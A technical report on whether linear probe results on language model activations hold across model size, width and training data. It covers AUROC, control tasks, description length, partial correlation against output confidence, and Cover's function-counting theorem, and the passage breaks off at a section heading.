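# Do interpretability probe results hold across model size, width and training data?

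## What is a probe, and what would it mean for its result to be stable?

A probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's internal activations to test whether some property of the text can be read from them. The property may be a word's part of speech, whether a statement is true, or whether a request asks for something harmful. Training changes only the probe's weights, not the language model's. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the linear probe to examine neural networks layer by layer. By 2021 the method was common enough to warrant a critical survey, Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers*.

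Most probe results come from one model or a handful, often small open ones, and readers then apply the conclusions to larger models that nobody probed. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports that the vast majority of work on the inner workings of neural networks has studied just three model families, and treats it as an open question whether the conclusions hold elsewhere. The question also matters in practice because developers can use probes to detect jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training). Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that linear probes do this about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the model's size, with almost no extra computation. But Wu and Wei (2026) point out in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* that each new model needs its own probe and new labels,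 and its developers do not know in advance how well that probe will work.

### Inside a language model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Nearly all current models are transformers, which start with a list of numbers (a vector) for each token, called its embedding, and pass it through a stack of layers. Each layer takes this list as input and adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the sum into next-token probabilities. In this report, an activation is the vector that the model holds for one token at one layer.

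Each layer has an attention part and a small network (an MLP). The attention part consists of several attention heads that work in parallel, each copying its own kind of information from earlier tokens to later ones. The MLP works on each token separately. Depth is the number of layers. Width, written d, is the number of entries in the residual stream vector, which ranges from a few hundred in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Model size is the number of parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

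### Fitting a linear probe

Suppose the question is whether a model's activations separate true statements from false ones. Wu and Wei build their examples in pairs: "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" is true, and the same sentence with "United States Marine Corps" is false. They label the false statement 1 and the true one 0. They run each statement through the model and save the activation at the last token of the prompt, at several depths between 40% and 100% of the way up the stack. The probe turns each activation h into one number:

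$$\text{score} = w \cdot h + b$$

Here w is a vector of d weights, one for each entry of h, and b is a constant. w·h is the sum of the entries of h, each multiplied by its weight. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model has a width of 3,584, so a probe on it has 3,585 numbers to fit.

For example, a probe on a made-up model of width three might have w = (0.5, −1.0, 2.0) and b = −0.2. If the false statement has the activation (1.0, 0.4, 0.6), it scores 0.5 − 0.4 + 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.1. If the true one has (1.2, 0.9, 0.1), it scores 0.6 − 0.9 + 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.3. With the threshold at zero, the probe classifies both correctly.

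The weights come from logistic regression, which converts each score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), and adjusts w and b to bring the probabilities as close as possible to the labels of the training examples. A penalty on large weights limits how much the probe fits chance patterns in those examples. Wu and Wei try eight penalty strengths and, for most models, five depths, and choose one of each for every run. They then score the probe on 36,000 test examples not used in training. For the truth task, they hold out whole relations, so a relation in the test set, such as "served in", never appears in the probe's training examples.

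A good result on such a test means that a weighted sum of the activations can recover the label. It doesn't show whether the model uses that information, which Belinkov counts as a main limitation of the method. It also doesn't show whether the probe picked up the property or something correlated with it. Control tasks and partial correlation, the subject of the next section, are meant to address this second problem.

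### Accuracy, AUROC and rank correlation

A probe might score two false test statements at 1.1 and 0.2, and two true ones at −0.3 and 0.5. Accuracy is the share of statements classified correctly at a chosen threshold. With a threshold of zero, the probe classifies three of the four correctly, so its accuracy is 75%. AUROC, which needs no threshold, is the chance that a random positive example (here, a false statement) scores above a random negative one. Of the four possible pairs of a false and a true statement, three are in the right order, so AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

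Now suppose every score is one unit higher on a second model. All four statements then score above zero, so accuracy drops to 50%, but AUROC stays at 0.75 because the order has not changed. Accuracy also depends on the mix of examples. If 95 of 100 statements are true, a probe that always answers "true" has 95% accuracy but an AUROC of 0.5. AUROC is therefore the safer measure for comparing models, though a monitor in use still needs someone to set a threshold. Wu and Wei report probe error, which is 1 minus AUROC.

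Some properties, such as a model's loss on each token, are quantities rather than pairs of classes. The loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) uses Spearman's rank correlation to measure how well a probe tracks this loss. The method ranks both sets of values and correlates the ranks. If four tokens rank 1, 2, 3, 4 by loss and 1, 3, 2, 4 by probe score, the correlation is 0.8. Identical orders give 1, opposite orders give −1, and unrelated orders give about 0. On GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with 124 million parameters, Carmichael's probe reached 0.514 before any correction for confounds.

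### Four things that can hold or fail

"The probe result holds on other models" can mean four different things, and some can be true when others are false. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, makes a similar distinction for attention heads. Two models can both have heads that do a certain job, but at different depths or in different regions of weight space.

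The size of the score is the most fragile part of a probe result. One of Wu and Wei's truth probes has an AUROC of 0.82 on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 0.944 on the largest. Neither number holds for language models in general, even if the change between them is regular, as a later section describes.

The qualitative conclusion, that the property is present or absent, easily survived that change of size. But it depends on where the threshold between present and absent is set. Carmichael uses a rank correlation corrected for output confidence and counts scores of 0.15 and below as undetected, because untrained probes, probes with shuffled labels and probes with too little data all score around or below that value. Healthy signal starts at 0.21, because the weakest of six Pythia models that had the signal scored 0.208. This upper threshold is less well justified than the lower one because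 it only reflects those six models' scores, and Carmichael treats scores between the two thresholds as undecided only within the Pythia suite. A small shift in score would change the verdict for a model like Google's Gemma 3 4B, which scored 0.191.

A third claim concerns the layer where the property is found. Layer 12 is the top of a 12-layer model but only a third of the way up a 36-layer one, so researchers usually compare relative depth. Even by that measure, Carmichael's best layer ranged from 0% to 81% of the way up across 14 models from six families. The 0% comes from Llama 3.2 3B, where the profile is flat and no layer exceeds 0.12. A search over layers always returns a best layer, even when there is little to find. The best layer is also hard to identify when many layers score about equally high. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), AUROC varied by at most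 0.04 between layers from three-eighths of the depth upward in all three models, so noise may well determine which layer scores best. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) found broad plateaus in some of its eight models and narrow peaks in others, at different depths, and argues for choosing the layer separately for each model.

The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of layers. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probed ELMo, an older language model, for parts of speech. The first layer had higher accuracy than the second, 97.2% to 96.6%. After they subtracted the same probe's accuracy on random labels, the second layer scored higher, 31.4 to 26.0.

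The last part of the result is the direction of the weight vector w in activation space. This direction can change when the probe is refitted, so a single probe's w may not be "the truth direction" of the model. Cosine similarity compares two directions, and is 1 if they are parallel and 0 if they are perpendicular. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) fitted ten toxicity probes, each on a different sample of 500 examples from the same data, and the average similarity between them was only 0.25. Good accuracy does not guarantee a stable direction. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), which probes a network on maze puzzles, reports several probes with accuracies between 77.8% and 84.9% whose directions did not reproduce across random seeds.

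How can probes that point in different directions do equally well? Imagine two entries of h that always have the same value. The weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) then give the same score on every example, yet their cosine similarity is 0. Real activations have a lot of this redundancy. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) puts the effective number of dimensions in its data below 100, in a space of 8,192, and proposes a similarity that takes the redundancy into account:

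$$\frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much each entry varies and which entries vary together. The formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores, which is 1 in the two-entry example. It predicted almost perfectly how well a truth probe from one domain would work in another (R² of 0.98, against 0.56 for plain cosine similarity). So the toxicity probes may disagree less than the 0.25 among them suggests.

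Part of the instability comes from the fitting method. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) refitted each of 150 probes on five overlapping sets of questions and, for each probe, measured the similarity between the two weight vectors that differed most. The median was 0.82 on one model and 0.84 on the other. For a simpler direction, the difference between the two classes' average activations, it was 0.99 on both. Logistic regression can put weight on an entry only because this cancels noise the entry shares with a more informative one, and the entries it uses this way vary with the sample. Researchers can check a direction's stability before interpreting it. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) redrew its 32 training pairs 200 times, refitted the probe each time, and accepted the direction as stable if the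 refitted directions' average similarity to the original exceeded 0.8.

These comparisons are all within one model, and comparing raw probe weights between models is meaningless. Elhage and colleagues note that one can rotate the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. That rotation would change every probe direction. If the models differ in width, the two weight vectors also have different numbers of entries.

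### What changes when the model changes

Belinkov writes a probe's performance as a function of the probe, the model, the data used to train the model and the data used to train the probe. People call both datasets "training data", which can cause confusion. The pretraining corpus is the text the language model learned from, typically hundreds of billions of tokens or more. The probe training set is the labelled examples used to fit w and b; Wu and Wei's range from 32 examples to a million. Carmichael, for instance, fits probes on Wikipedia text to models that were pretrained on quite different mixtures. A researcher can change the probe training set by refitting a few thousand weights, but needs another language model to change the pretraining corpus.

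Model size is even harder to change on its own. Llama 3.2 1B has 16 layers, a width of 2,048 and 32 attention heads, while Llama 3.2 3B has 28 layers, a width of 3,072 and 24 heads. According to Carmichael, the two models also differ in their distillation, the part of training that uses a larger model's outputs. If a probe works on one model and fails on the other, any of these differences could be the cause.

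*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced a suite of models that removes some of them. Its eight model sizes share a tokenizer and batch size, and each was trained on about 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of English text, in the same order. The suite includes 154 checkpoints of every model. A second set of all eight sizes was trained on a version of the Pile without near-duplicates. That version has only 207 billion tokens, so those models went through it about one and a half times.

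| Model | Layers | Width | Heads | Learning rate (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 512 | 8 | 10.0 |
| 160M | 12 | 768 | 12 | 6.0 |
| 410M | 24 | 1,024 | 16 | 3.0 |
| 1B | 16 | 2,048 | 8 | 3.0 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 2,048 | 16 | 2.0 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 2,560 | 32 | 1.6 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 4,096 | 32 | 1.2 |
| 12B | 36 | 5,120 | 40 | 1.2 |

In these models the number of parameters outside the embeddings is almost exactly 12 × layers × width², so a larger model has to be deeper, wider or both. A few pairs come close to a clean comparison. The 1.4B model has the same number of layers and heads as the 410M model but is twice as wide, and the 6.9B model likewise differs from the 2.8B model in width but not in layers or heads. The 1B and 1.4B models share a width and differ in layers and heads. Even within these pairs, the learning rate (the size of each training step) differs. The effect of the random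 starting point can be checked only in the smaller models. A later release has nine runs from different starting points for each of several sizes up to 410M, and Trott used four of those sizes.

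## How much of a probe's score comes from something else?

A researcher needs to know what contributes to a probe's score before comparing it between models. Suppose a probe separates false statements from true ones with an AUROC of 0.9. The probe may be detecting how the model represents truth. But if the false statements also contain rarer words, or leave the model less sure of what comes next, a probe that tracked either difference could score just as well. The score could then differ between models that represent truth in the same way.

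### Random baselines

The simplest controls break one part of the set-up and measure the remaining score. Shuffling the labels breaks the link between activations and property, so the probe can fit only chance patterns. Carmichael shuffled the labels ten times on GPT-2 and got an average score of 0.014, against 0.292 for the real probe. Another control leaves the probe's weights at random values to measure how well an arbitrary direction scores. The result is usually close to zero, but on the smallest Pythia model it was 0.078, about a quarter of the trained probe's 0.301.

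A more demanding baseline is a probe trained on the activations of a language model with random weights. This model has learned nothing, but its activations still differ from word to word, so the probe can learn from them that "the" is an article. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, note that probes are not substantially more accurate on pretrained models than on random ones. High accuracy on a pretrained model may therefore depend little on what the model learned in pretraining.

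In other experiments, the untrained model does behave differently from the trained one. *Syntactic Perturbations Reveal Representational Correlates of Hierarchical Phrase Structure* (Alleman, Mamou and colleagues, 2021) swapped words or phrases in a sentence and measured how much the activations of BERT, an early Google transformer, changed. In untrained copies, the change was the same at every layer and for every kind of swap, so the variation across layers and swaps in the trained model must come from training.

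None of these baselines can distinguish a probe that detects the intended property from one that detects a correlate the model also learned in training. For example, a probe meant to detect errors would beat all of them even if it tracked only the model's output confidence.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang's control task measures how much a probe can achieve by memorising words. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. For example, "dog" might be tagged as an adverb in every sentence. Because the tags are random, grammatical information doesn't help, and the probe has to identify each word from its activation and memorise its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

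Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe on the first layer of ELMo had 97.2% accuracy on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units had 97.3% and 92.8% accuracy, a selectivity of 4.5. Its extra tenth of a point on the real tags may come from its greater capacity rather than anything in ELMo. On a harder task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, the same kind of probe did slightly better on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

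Dropout, the usual remedy at the time, switches off random parts of the probe during training, but it did not reliably help. Cutting the probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 did help. Accuracy on random tags fell to 80.6%, while accuracy on real tags barely changed, at 97.2%.

Selectivity may also explain the reversal between ELMo's layers described in the previous section. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would give probes there a small advantage on any task where knowing the word is enough.

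Selectivity shows how well a probe could do by memorising, but it doesn't show how the probe solved the real task, so a highly selective linear probe can still track a correlate of the target property. Carmichael makes this objection about output confidence. A probe can do far better than it would on random labels and still add little to what the model's output already shows.

### Description length

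Voita and Titov address the same problem, that real and random tags can give similar accuracies, by measuring how much effort the probe needs to reach its accuracy. In their setup, Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have a probe that assigns probability p to the correct label, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and about 0.015 bits at p = 0.99. But Bob does not start with the probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to get the probe to him.

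In the version they call the online code, Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without a probe, at log₂ K bits each for K classes. Both sides train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses its predictions to send the next batch. They retrain on everything sent so far and carry on, roughly doubling the amount each time, until Bob has all the labels. The total is

$$\text{total bits} = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{B}\ \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{batch } j} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_i}$$

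Here n₁ is the number of labels in the first batch, B is the number of batches, and qᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on all earlier batches assigns to the correct label of example i. A probe that learns the task from few examples gives a short code. Voita and Titov also tried a version that directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights, and the two versions gave consistent results.

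| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code for real tags (kbit) | Code for random tags (kbit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags took far more bits to encode. The code lengths also stayed stable across ten probe settings, whereas Hewitt and Liang had to search for settings that gave good selectivity.

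The code for real tags is shorter at layer 1 than at layer 2, so description length ranks layer 1 first again, reversing the ranking by selectivity. The best layer therefore depends on the control, even for one model and one property. Like selectivity, description length can't rule out a confound. If a confound predicts the labels well, the probe can learn it from few examples, and the code is short.

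### Removing a named correlate

Researchers can rule out a particular correlate only if they name it and measure it. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a probe that predicts grammatical category with 85% accuracy. Many words nearly always belong to one category, so the probe's accuracy may come from information about which word it is.

Regression is the standard way to remove such an effect. Alleman and colleagues found that BERT's activations changed more when they swapped verb phrases than noun phrases. But verb phrases tend to be longer, so swapping them moves more words. They therefore estimated the difference while controlling for any smooth effect of length, and a strong difference remained in the middle layers. They used the same method to check that BERT's sensitivity to phrase boundaries was not just due to words in the same phrase occurring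 together more often.

Shen and colleagues run the regression in the opposite direction. Their encoding probe predicts the activations from a list of features, and its error is the share of the variation in the activations that the features leave unexplained. They then remove one group of features, refit, and measure how much the error rises. In BERT, removing the grammatical features raised the error, though less than removing the word features did. The error rose even with the word features still in the regression, so the words alone do not account for the grammatical information.

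This method also measures different properties on one scale, which ordinary probes cannot do. On the speech model wav2vec2, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. Yet removing the features for speech sounds raised the unexplained share more than removing the speaker's identity did. In a version fine-tuned to recognise speakers, a probe could still identify speech sounds from the top layers, although those sounds accounted for almost none of the variation there.

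A property that explains little of the variation in activations may still be important for monitoring. On GPT-2, the ten directions along which activations vary most account for only 3.7% of Carmichael's probe direction, so that signal might well appear negligible in an encoding probe's results. Shen and colleagues also warn that the ranking of features depends on which ones the researcher includes and how many dimensions each has.

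### Partial correlation

Partial correlation turns the same idea into a single number for an ordinary probe. Let x be the probe's score, y the property and z the confound. Then

$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\, r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{xz}^2)(1 - r_{yz}^2)}}$$

where each r on the right is an ordinary correlation between two of the three. To see where this comes from, scale all three variables to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The best straight-line prediction of x from z is then r_xz·z, and it leaves the error x − r_xz·z. The error for y is y − r_yz·z. The numerator is the covariance of these two errors, and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations. So the partial correlation is the correlation between what z fails to predict in x and what it fails to predict in y.

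For an invented example, suppose a probe's score correlates 0.50 with a model's loss, the score correlates 0.60 with the model's uncertainty, and the uncertainty correlates 0.60 with the loss. The result is

$$\frac{0.50 - 0.60 \times 0.60}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.36)(1 - 0.36)}} = \frac{0.14}{0.64} \approx 0.22$$

If uncertainty were the only link between the score and the loss, we would expect them to have a correlation of 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36. If the raw correlation were exactly 0.36, no correlation would remain after controlling for uncertainty.

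Controlling for a third variable can also raise a correlation. On Pythia 410M, Carmichael's probe had a raw correlation of 0.175 with the loss, and controlling only for the length of the activation vector raised this to 0.212. This can happen when the third variable affects the probe's score but has little to do with the loss, so controlling for it removes noise from the score.

The rank version applies the formula to ranks, as Spearman's correlation does. It captures any consistently rising or falling relationship, not only a linear one, and a few tokens with enormous losses cannot dominate it. With several confounds, one regresses the ranks of x on the ranks of all the confounds together, does the same for y, and correlates the two sets of residuals.

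### What output confidence accounts for

Carmichael's probe predicts which tokens the model will have high loss on. Output confidence is the obvious confound, because loss is usually high when confidence is low. A probe that only measured confidence would be useless to anyone who can already see the model's probabilities.

Carmichael removes confidence from the labels to keep the probe from relying on it. A linear regression predicts the loss on each token of a Wikipedia training set from the output confidence and the norm of the activation (its length as a vector). A token gets the label 1 if its actual loss is above this prediction and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model gives its most likely token a probability of 0.9. The loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11, if that token comes next, and at least −ln 0.1, or about 2.30, if another one does. As long as the regression predicts a loss between these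 two values, the label is 1 exactly when the model's confident guess was wrong.

The linear probe learns to predict these yes-or-no labels. On new text, Carmichael computes the rank partial correlation between the probe's score and the actual loss, controlling for the same two numbers.

| Controls | GPT-2 124M | Qwen2.5 7B | Pythia 410M |
|---|---|---|---|
| None ("raw") | 0.514 | 0.650 | 0.175 |
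| Confidence | 0.289 | 0.236 | 0.092 |
| Confidence and norm | 0.289 | 0.240 | 0.107 |
| Confidence, norm and entropy | 0.211 | 0.103 | 0.035 |

Carmichael does not explicitly say which probe produced the raw figures. Most likely it is the same probe, trained on labels with confidence already removed, because the method section defines only that one and the 0.289 on GPT-2 nearly matches the 0.288 reported for it elsewhere. If so, 0.514 is not the score of an ordinary probe trained on the loss itself. Confidence would help an ordinary probe predict the loss, so its score might drop even more under the controls.

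Across 14 models from six families, controlling for confidence and norm lowered the correlation by 60.3% on average, from 43.8% on GPT-2 to 75.8% on Llama 3.1 8B. These percentages are relative drops in correlation, such as (0.514 − 0.289) / 0.514, not shares of the information in the activations. Carmichael's claim is therefore too strong when he says that half to three-quarters of what probes find is "output confidence in disguise." The measurement also covers only this one target, so it does not show that a probe for truth or for harmful requests would lose as much.

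The last row of the table, which adds entropy as a control, matters at least as much as the 60.3% average, because that average comes from the weaker set of controls. Entropy measures how spread out the whole next-token distribution is, while confidence measures only its peak. Controlling for entropy makes sense because a model's expected loss on each token would equal the entropy if its probabilities were exactly right. Adding this control lowers Qwen2.5 7B's score from 0.240 to 0.103. That is below the 0.15 that Carmichael treats as the limit of detection, although that limit was set for scores with only the two standard controls.

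### The output-controlled residual

Summaries of the output other than confidence and entropy might account for still more of the score. Carmichael's stricter test looks for them by training a small network, with 64 hidden units, to predict the loss from the final layer's activation, which the model converts directly into next-token probabilities. The test then controls for this prediction along with confidence and norm, and the partial correlation that remains is the output-controlled residual.

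On GPT-2 the residual is 0.140, about half the probe's score of 0.288 at the same layer under the standard controls. So the middle of the model holds some information about upcoming errors that this network did not recover at the end. In the models where the standard score was very low, the residual was also close to zero. A later section on differences between architectures discusses this pattern.

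A network can fail to recover information that is present. Carmichael widened the network to as many as 512 units on Qwen2.5 7B and the residual stayed stable, so the network's size was not the bottleneck there, but a different kind of predictor might do better. The test also does not control for entropy separately, and a small network may poorly approximate the entropy of a distribution over tens of thousands of tokens.

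### Is the test circular?

Carmichael removes confidence from the labels and again when scoring the probe. This procedure might produce a positive score by construction, but Carmichael offers six tests as evidence that it does not.

One check uses separate documents to fit the regression that defines the labels, which changed the scores of four models by at most 0.017. Two others are the random baselines described earlier, with shuffled labels and with untrained probes, and both gave scores near zero. Another replaces the probe with simple statistics of the activation, such as the sum of its squared entries or the share of active entries. On GPT-2 these scored between −0.110 and −0.002, so not every function of the activation predicts the labels. In the remaining two, the probe itself failed under the same procedure. It scored 0.091 on Llama 3.2 3B, and −0.029 on Qwen2.5 7B when Carmichael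 trained it on general web text instead of Wikipedia.

Together, these results make it unlikely that the procedure itself produces the scores. The web-text failure supports that conclusion, but it also shows that changing the probe's training set can eliminate a model's good score.

A linear regression removes only the linear effect of confidence, so the probe could still exploit a nonlinear effect left in the labels. Carmichael checked this by replacing the linear control with a small network that predicts the loss from confidence and norm. The score on GPT-2 was then 0.319, slightly higher than with the linear control, so a nonlinear effect of confidence does not explain the score. However, all of these checks test only for confounds already on the list and could not reveal a missing one.

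### Comparing the probe with confidence directly

For error detection, a probe can also be compared directly with the model's confidence, without the correction. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) asked seven models 500 trivia questions and tested how well a linear probe and the model's confidence predicted which answers were wrong. They measured confidence as the probability the model gave its own answer, adjusted for length. In their results table, confidence had the higher AUROC on all five models with at least 410M parameters, by 0.023 to 0.101. The probe had the higher AUROC on the two smaller models, by 0.032 and 0.008. Their text instead reports six models and a gap of up to 0.157, which the table does not support. Confidence did better on the larger models even though the comparison favoured the probe, since they used its best layer and reported its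 best result over five token positions.

The probe does have one advantage in that study, because it can give a score before the model has written anything, while confidence in an answer can be measured only after the model has answered. The AUROC of this early score was modest, at 0.663 on Pythia 1.4B and 0.630 on Qwen2.5 7B.

A probe that detects errors less well than confidence may still help if it catches errors that confidence misses. Carmichael counted these errors, defining an error as a token with a loss above the median. When each method flagged 10% of tokens on GPT-2, the errors that only the probe caught made up 10.8% of all errors. Random flags in place of the probe's would have caught 8.1%, because any two methods that disagree will catch some different errors. At a flag rate of 20%, the figures were 14.9% for the probe and 13.0% for random flags. The probe therefore added two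 or three percentage points over random flagging.

Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, made a fairer comparison by fitting the baseline to the same labels as the probe. They wrote physics problems containing an irrelevant detail, such as the floor area of the laboratory, and tried to predict whether changing that detail would noticeably lower Qwen2.5 7B's probability for the correct answer. The probe had an AUROC of 0.760, compared with 0.651 for a classifier that used only the words of the problem and 0.727 for one that used the entropy of the model's next token. The activations therefore seem to add a lot when compared with the words alone, but much less when compared with the entropy.

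To judge the probe's remaining lead of 0.033, Mishra and colleagues resampled the 135 groups of problems 10,000 times and scored both methods on each resampled set. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.074 to 0.141. They also added activations to a baseline that combined nine measurements, including entropy, answer probability and prompt length. This raised the baseline's AUROC by 0.067, with an interval from −0.001 to 0.137. The activations may well add something, but 135 groups are too few to show it. Mishra and colleagues recommend this kind of fitted, paired comparison as the default for probe studies. Their results support this, since the choice of baseline changed the probe's lead from 0.109 to 0.033.

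The clearest evidence that activations hold more information than token probabilities comes from predicting a different target, the model's stated confidence. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemma 3 27B to state how confident it was in its answers. Six measures based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence. The activation at the line break just after the answer explained 38%, even though the request for a confidence rating came later in the text.

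This shows that stated confidence draws on information besides token probabilities, but not that the extra information is better at finding errors. The average log-probability of the answer's tokens separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.71 for stated confidence.

### Limits of partial correlation

Partial correlation controls only for the confounds included in the analysis. As with entropy, adding one more can matter a lot. Question difficulty is another possible confound, and studies of model errors often leave it out. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, predicted whether a 2.6-billion-parameter model would solve logic puzzles. The model is "looped", meaning it runs the same layers several times for each token. On 599 new puzzles, adding activations to a baseline of answer length and token confidence raised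 the AUROC by 0.095. When Kirin added the length of the required proof and of the prompt to the baseline, the gain fell to 0.032 (95% interval −0.031 to 0.098).

Comparing a correct and an incorrect answer to the same puzzle controls for every property of the puzzle, including those nobody thought to measure. Kirin did this in a separate test, reading the activations over the first 48 tokens of the reasoning, before either answer had stated a conclusion. The probe scored the correct answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs, so its signal is not only puzzle difficulty, at least on this task. The two texts still differ, however, and across puzzles a language model fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens predicted correctness about as well as the probe did.

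When confounds overlap, it is also hard to say how much each one accounts for. Carmichael attributed about 67% of the raw signal to four confounds combined: confidence, entropy, token frequency, and how unusual the activation is. But the share credited to confidence ranged from −2% to 26%, depending on the order in which the confounds entered the calculation.

A confound that is on the list but badly measured causes a different error. Take another invented case, in which uncertainty correlates 0.60 with both the probe's score and the loss, and the raw correlation is 0.36. The true partial correlation is zero. Now suppose the researcher has only a noisy measure of uncertainty, which correlates 0.70 with the real thing. Its correlations with the score and the loss drop to 0.42, and the formula gives

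$$\frac{0.36 - 0.42^2}{1 - 0.42^2} = \frac{0.184}{0.824} \approx 0.22$$

The earlier example gave the same 0.22, but there the probe did contribute something of its own, so we can't distinguish the two cases from the number alone. Output confidence has this problem because, although a program can compute it exactly, it measures the model's uncertainty imperfectly. That is one reason adding entropy lowers Carmichael's scores further. Shen and colleagues have the same problem because they represent words by a standard set of word vectors, and whatever those vectors miss about a word could appear in their results as a contribution of grammar.

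The opposite error is to control for something the property itself affects. Alleman and colleagues found that BERT's activations changed more when the two swapped words were further apart in the sentence's grammatical structure. This relationship became much weaker when they controlled for changes in attention. Because attention is how the model brings in context, they concluded that it is part of how BERT responds to grammar, not that the relationship was spurious. A confound could have weakened the relationship in the same way, so only their knowledge of the mechanism justified this reading. If a property affects the outcome entirely through the controlled variable, the partial correlation is zero however strong the effect.

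Output confidence may be a consequence in this sense. If a model represents that its next guess is likely to be wrong, training should push it to use that information to lower its confidence. Controlling for confidence then removes the part of the representation that the model used. This is the right calculation for deciding whether to add a probe to a monitor that already sees the output, but it can mislead someone who wants to know what the model represents. A controlled score near zero fits both a model that has no information about its coming errors and one that has this information and expresses all of it in its output.

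## How does a model's width affect what a probe finds?

Width affects a probe result in two ways. A wider model has more room to represent properties of the text, so a probe may have more to find. It also gives the probe more weights, one for each entry of the activation, which help it fit its training labels even if the activations carry no information about them. Either effect can cause a difference in score between a narrow and a wide model. The second is easier to work out because part of it can be calculated exactly for linear probes.

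### How many labellings a probe can fit

Suppose a researcher labels 2,000 activations by tossing a coin for each. A linear probe may still be able to classify all of them correctly. In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover worked out how often this is possible for points in general position, which means they have no special alignments, such as four points in one plane in three dimensions. Reed and Marks (1999), in *Neural Smithing*, give the result for a classifier with a constant term b, like the probes in this report. In d dimensions, it can separate every labelling of up to d + 1 points and exactly half of all labellings of 2(d + 1) points.

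In a plane, d is 2, so a straight line can separate all 8 labellings of three points. With four points it can separate 14 of the 16. If the points form a square, the two exceptions are the labellings in which adjacent corners always have different labels. With six points it can separate 32 of the 64, which is half.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the count by adding one point at a time. Let C(n, k) be the number of labellings of n points that a hyperplane through the origin can separate in k dimensions. Now add a point. For some of the old labellings, a separating hyperplane can pass exactly through the new point. A slight tilt then puts that point on either side, so the old labelling gives two new ones. Every other old labelling gives only one. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point uses up one dimension of freedom, so there are C(n, k − 1) labellings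 of the first kind, and

$$C(n+1, k) = C(n, k) + C(n, k-1)$$

The constant b acts like one more entry that always equals 1, so a probe on a model of width d has k = d + 1. Applying the rule repeatedly, starting from the two labellings of a single point, gives the share of all labellings that the probe can separate:

$$\frac{C(n, d+1)}{2^n} = \frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}} \sum_{i=0}^{d} \binom{n-1}{i}$$

This is also the chance of getting at most d heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin. For 2,000 examples, the number of heads in 1,999 tosses averages 999.5, with a standard deviation of about 22, so the share rises from nearly 0% to nearly 100% over a narrow range of widths around 1,000.

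| Width | Share of labellings of 2,000 points that a linear probe can separate |
|---|---|
| 512 | less than 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ |
| 896 | about 2 in a million |
| 999 | exactly half |
| 1,024 | about 87% |
| 5,120 | all |

At width 5,120, a probe can fit all 2,000 random labels. At width 512 it almost certainly can't, although by a rough calculation a least-squares fit would still get about 72% of the training examples right. On new examples with new random labels, both probes would average 50%.

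Training accuracy would therefore rise from 72% to 100% between these two models for reasons unrelated to what either model represents. Testing on held-out examples removes this error, except in tests like Hewitt and Liang's control task, where tags memorised in training are also correct on the test set. Because extra width may make memorising easier, a researcher should measure selectivity on each model rather than reuse a value from a narrower one.

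### Regularisation can reverse a trend

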